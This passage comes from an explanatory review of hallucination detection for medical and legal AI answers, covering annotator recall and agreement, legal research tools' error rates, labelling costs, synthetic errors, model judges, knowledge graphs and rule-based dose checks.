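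The model in these theorems receives no prompts. The detector has unlimited computing power and perfectly accurate examples, and it may take any finite time to succeed. Karbasi and colleagues argue that these simplifications strengthen the negative result, since a task that is impossible under these conditions should be no easier in practice. But they also make the positive result less useful. The detector in the second proof never generalises from one error to another, so it would learn nothing about 300 mg from a label on 310 mg. It also determines only whether the model ever hallucinates, not whether a particular answer is wrong. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a practical detector would need.

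The paper presents the result as support for expert feedback, but the proof requires only that the labels be correct. A program that calculates a dose by multiplying 15 by 12 could label it as well as a doctor. The negative theorem rules out only a guarantee that holds for every possible truth and every order of examples, so an anomaly detector built from correct answers can still catch many errors if they look unusual.

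### How often medical labellers miss errors

The theorem assumes correct labels, which are hard to get for long medical answers. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Six AI researchers, six students in medical training and eight medical professionals first marked errors section by section. GPT-5 then searched for errors they had missed. Where the labels for a section conflicted, Cecil and Freedman asked general practitioners and fact-checkers to decide. They recruited both through Prolific, which reviews doctors' professional certificates and tests fact-checkers' skills.

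On a first pass, individual labellers caught only about a fifth of the errors in the final answer key. Recall against the general practitioners' rulings was 12% for the medical professionals, 22% for the students and 37% for the AI researchers. The groups labelled different sections, so the ranking is uncertain, but the medical professionals may have done worse because they could rely on memory, while the students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for each answer. Not all the missed errors were trivial. The general practitioners reported a major error in 35% of their initial judgments.

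These omissions can make a good detector look useless. When Cecil and Freedman used only sections on which all the first-pass annotators agreed, the answer key contained just six errors. GPT-5 found five of them, but its precision was 2%. With the general practitioners' rulings added, its precision was 90% and its recall 71%. These figures are probably too high, because GPT-5 had flagged many of the sections for review and the practitioners saw its comments. New runs of GPT-5 and Google's Gemini had lower precision and recall, but their recall was still far above a single annotator's.

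The researchers found signs of the same problem in MedExpert, an existing dataset labelled by medical specialists. General practitioners confirmed 78% of the errors that GPT-5 reported in sections the specialists had left unmarked. Some of this disagreement arose because MedExpert's labels focused on clinical harm, while the general practitioners also counted minor mistakes.

### How often experts agree

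Raw agreement can be misleading when nearly every item has the same label. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of items on which two labellers agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

In Cecil and Freedman's study, two general practitioners reached the same verdict on 92 of 114 disputed sections, or 80.7%. But they found an error about 89% of the time, and two people who labelled at random at that rate would agree on about 79.8% of sections. Kappa is therefore (0.807 − 0.798)/(1 − 0.798), or about 0.04. Cecil and Freedman report Krippendorff's alpha, a closely related measure, as 0.05, with a margin of error from −0.12 to 0.27. The low score doesn't mean that doctors guess, because these two saw only sections that someone had already disputed,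 and so few of those were correct that a handful of disagreements pulls the score close to zero.

In other studies, labellers had narrower tasks. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), two clinical graduate students sorted a medical model's failures into three kinds. *Place Matters* (2025) had annotators check models' statements of the law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. For *HalluciGuard-eye* (Wu, Ai and Wu, 2026), five ophthalmologists looked for unsupported claims in reports on eye images. Two evaluators with medical backgrounds judged answers and stages of reasoning in *ClinHallu* (2026). In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators compared answers with a verified answer key and supporting evidence.

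| Study | What people judged | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Cecil and Freedman, general practitioners | Disputed sections of medical answers | 0.05 |
| Cecil and Freedman, first pass | All sections with claims | 0.15 |
| *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* | Kind of medical failure | 0.61 |
| *Place Matters* | Statements of local law | 0.66 |
| Wu and colleagues | Unsupported claims in eye reports | 0.72 |
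| *ClinHallu* | Medical answers and reasoning | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| *Halluscoring 2026* | Answers with a verified key | 0.94 to 0.98 |

The studies use slightly different measures and have different shares of errors, so small differences between their results mean little. Still, people agree almost perfectly when they only have to compare an answer with a key. The labellers then don't need domain knowledge, but whoever writes and verifies the key does.

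Reviews of health research often recommend expert review as the safest remedy, though the evidence is fairly thin. Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, examined 44 studies and rated 11 of them as high quality. They give a figure of 85 to 95% for systems with human review, but describe it as a reduction in hallucinations in one place and as accuracy in another. If a model is wrong 20% of the time, a 90% reduction leaves 2% of answers wrong, while 90% accuracy leaves 10% wrong. They also warn against treating an expert's verdict as the only right answer, because experts disagree in clinical practice. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, reviewed 21 sources, only five of which were empirical studies.

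### Legal answers

The correct answer to a legal question depends on the place and the date. In *Place Matters*, models hallucinated in 45% of cases for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. A labeller who knows Californian law may be little help in labelling answers about Australian law.

In the Stanford-led study *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested commercial research tools on 202 legal questions. The tools retrieve legal documents before they answer, and their makers had advertised them as avoiding hallucinations. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The best, Lexis+ AI, answered 65% of the questions accurately. These products have since changed, so the rates are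 mainly of historical interest.

An example from the researchers' preliminary tests shows why such answers are hard to label. Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws and linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned. But the answer relied on that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. A program that checks whether the cited case exists would accept the answer. Comparing the answer with the text of the case might not reveal the mistake, so the labeller has to know or find out that the law has changed.

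A company's definition of hallucination can also hide errors. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which could be true in the narrow sense that every link leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool would pass that test if it cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question, even when the case was irrelevant.

### General detectors in specialised fields

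Detectors without specialised training can be useful in medicine. Obeso and colleagues' general-purpose linear probes had the same recall on long medical answers as on ordinary factual ones. GPT-5's results in Cecil and Freedman's study are also fairly encouraging, since the researchers gave it only a prompt.

There is less evidence about law. *HalluDetect* (2025) compares a detector for legal chatbots with two general ones, HHEM 2.1 and LettuceDetect. Both general detectors judge a single turn of a conversation, so they could miss an answer that contradicts something said earlier. Language experts reviewed the detections. They can judge whether a reply agrees with the rest of a conversation, but not necessarily whether it states the law correctly.

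Classifiers trained on other fields are riskier because many of them lose a lot of accuracy on new datasets. A developer using one for medical or legal answers still needs some labels from that field to test it.

### What labels cost

Cecil and Freedman paid general practitioners $130 an hour and fact-checkers $30. The two groups agreed on 73% of the disputed sections, not far below the 81% on which two general practitioners agreed. Fact-checkers with good sources may therefore be adequate for many labels at less than a quarter of the price. But the two groups' verdicts are not interchangeable, because the general practitioners drew on clinical experience that published sources may not contain.

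For *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark of errors by legal AI agents, two experts worked four to six hours a day for 21 days, about 170 to 250 hours in total. They wrote reference labels where none existed and checked the rest. At $130 an hour, their work would cost $22,000 to $33,000. A company that sells legal software could easily afford that, but it is a lot for a university group.

A probe needs far less expert time. If labelling an answer takes five minutes, 100 answers would cost about $1,100 at the general practitioners' rate, and 1,000 would cost about $10,800. Having two people label each answer would double the cost.

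Reviewing flags soon costs more than labelling. At five minutes each and the same hourly rate, the 135 flags per 1,000 answers in the earlier example would cost roughly $1,460 to review. After about 7,400 answers, the hospital would have spent as much on reviewing flags as on labelling 1,000 answers for training. The usual complaint about expert labels leaves out this larger expense. Anomaly detectors also incur it, even if their developers never labelled an error.

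### Invented errors

A developer can ask a language model to write labelled errors instead of waiting for specialists to find them. Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, describe an early method developed at Amazon:

- A person describes each kind of error to be detected and gives one example.
- A language model writes three wrong replies of each kind for every correct one.
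- A language model scores the wrong replies and keeps the most plausible.

The generator is also instructed to match the style of the correct replies, so that a detector can't succeed just by noticing differences in length or tone. Detectors trained on these replies had an average F1 of 0.938 across three sets of conversations. But the test errors came from the same generators as the training errors, so the result doesn't show how well the detectors would find naturally occurring errors. The researchers chose nonsensical replies, confused names and irrelevant content as their main error types, all of which a non-specialist can recognise.

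To adapt the method to medicine, someone would have to describe mistakes such as multiplying the right dose per kilogram by the wrong weight. A pharmacist could write ten such descriptions in an afternoon, which is much less work than labelling thousands of answers. But the detector might miss types of error that the pharmacist didn't think of. Similarly, Basu and Huynh report that when teams attacked medical systems to find failures, those without enough clinical expertise often missed subtle but potentially harmful errors.

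The 2026 self-play method described earlier lets the generator choose its own errors, but it still relies on human labels and questions with known answers. Even deliberate errors can be hard to verify. Some prompts in Cecil and Freedman's study were designed to make a chatbot include a factual error. In 35 sections that should have contained one, neither the annotators nor GPT-5 noticed one. The errors may have been very subtle, or the chatbot may never have made them, and it takes someone qualified to tell which.

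### Models as judges

Labeling answers with a language model saves the most work, and in some studies the model agrees with people almost as closely as they agree with each other. In *ClinHallu*, kappa was 0.79 to 0.87 between the model and the two medically trained evaluators, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 between the evaluators.

Finding rare errors in a long text seems to be harder. *CARE* (2026) had clinicians and a model mark unsupported sentences in medical summaries. Depending on the dataset, agreement measured by F1 was 0.44 to 0.80 between two clinicians and 0.31 to 0.56 between a clinician and the model. On one dataset, the model found only 48% of the sentences that clinicians marked. Each labeller marked 2 to 32 sentences per dataset, so these figures are imprecise.

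A model judge can also agree with a human on most cases and still produce many false positives. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a model judged whether generated texts stated that a patient had a particular diagnosis. It agreed with a human annotator on 85% of 300 texts and missed no diagnosis, but 19 of its 51 positive judgments (37%) were wrong. If a judge with that error rate labelled errors to train a probe, more than a third of the examples labelled as errors would be correct answers.

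A probe can tolerate some wrong labels if they are random. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* reports that flipping 37% of the labels reduced a classifier's accuracy at distinguishing two kinds of medical failure from 66.3% to 60.7%. Chance was 50%, so the classifier kept about two thirds of its advantage over guessing. But a judge's mistakes are often not random, and a probe trained on consistently mistaken labels would learn the mistakes. In the same paper, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the existing labels on 88% of one kind of failure but only 44% of the other.

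So specialists still have to test the judge on a large enough sample. With 51 positive verdicts, the 37% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Testing the judge on a few hundred answers is much less work than labelling everything, but developers have to repeat the test when they change the model or the type of question.

### Knowledge graphs

A detector can split an answer into claims and look in a knowledge graph for a connection that supports each one, such as a link between a disease and a drug that treats it. Wu and colleagues built a graph for ophthalmology with 47,832 items and 156,294 connections, taken from clinical guidelines, classification systems and published research. Software extracted most of these, so nobody had to enter them by hand.

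Experts still wrote the guidelines, and senior specialists settled conflicts between sources that the rules could not resolve. Ophthalmologists labelled eye damage in 1,500 images and annotated 2,000 pairs of responses used to train the system. An audit of 3,000 connections in the graph found support for 92.7% of them. If the rest of the graph is similar, about 11,400 connections lack support.

The graph is least helpful where knowledge is rare or new. When the researchers removed connections involving rare or recently introduced items, the share of critical evidence the system retrieved fell from 87.6% to 63.7%, and the measured hallucination rate rose from 22.2% to 32.1%. Part of that rise may come from how they measured hallucination. They counted a claim as hallucinated if neither the image nor the graph supported it, so deleting a connection could cause a true claim to be counted as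 a hallucination. Similarly, a true statement about a new drug could trigger a false alarm until somebody updates the graph.

### Answers that a program can check

A program can check some answers without a specialist or a trained judge. It can run code against tests, look up whether a court case exists, or multiply a child's weight by the maximum dose per kilogram. The dose check would always reject a 300 mg dose for a 12-kilogram child, even if the model gave that answer confidently in every sample.

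Checking only the result can miss faulty reasoning. A model that misreads a child's weight as 10 kg and the maximum dose as 18 mg per kilogram still gets the correct answer of 180 mg, because the two errors cancel out. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) criticises an earlier benchmark of medical calculations for grading only the final number and allowing a wide tolerance. The paper's replacement has a language model check each step. The model agreed with experts between 78% and 98% of the time, depending on the step, and more often than non-experts did.

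Checking answers like these requires less expertise. A pharmacist has to choose the rule, note the exceptions and revise it when guidance changes, but doesn't have to look at each answer. However, the program checks only what the rule covers. It would accept 180 mg for a child with a liver condition that makes paracetamol unsafe. A pharmacy study that Heydari and Alavi include tested eight AI systems on four clinical scenarios and found that 75% of the systems overlooked contraindications, the conditions under which a patient should not take a drug.
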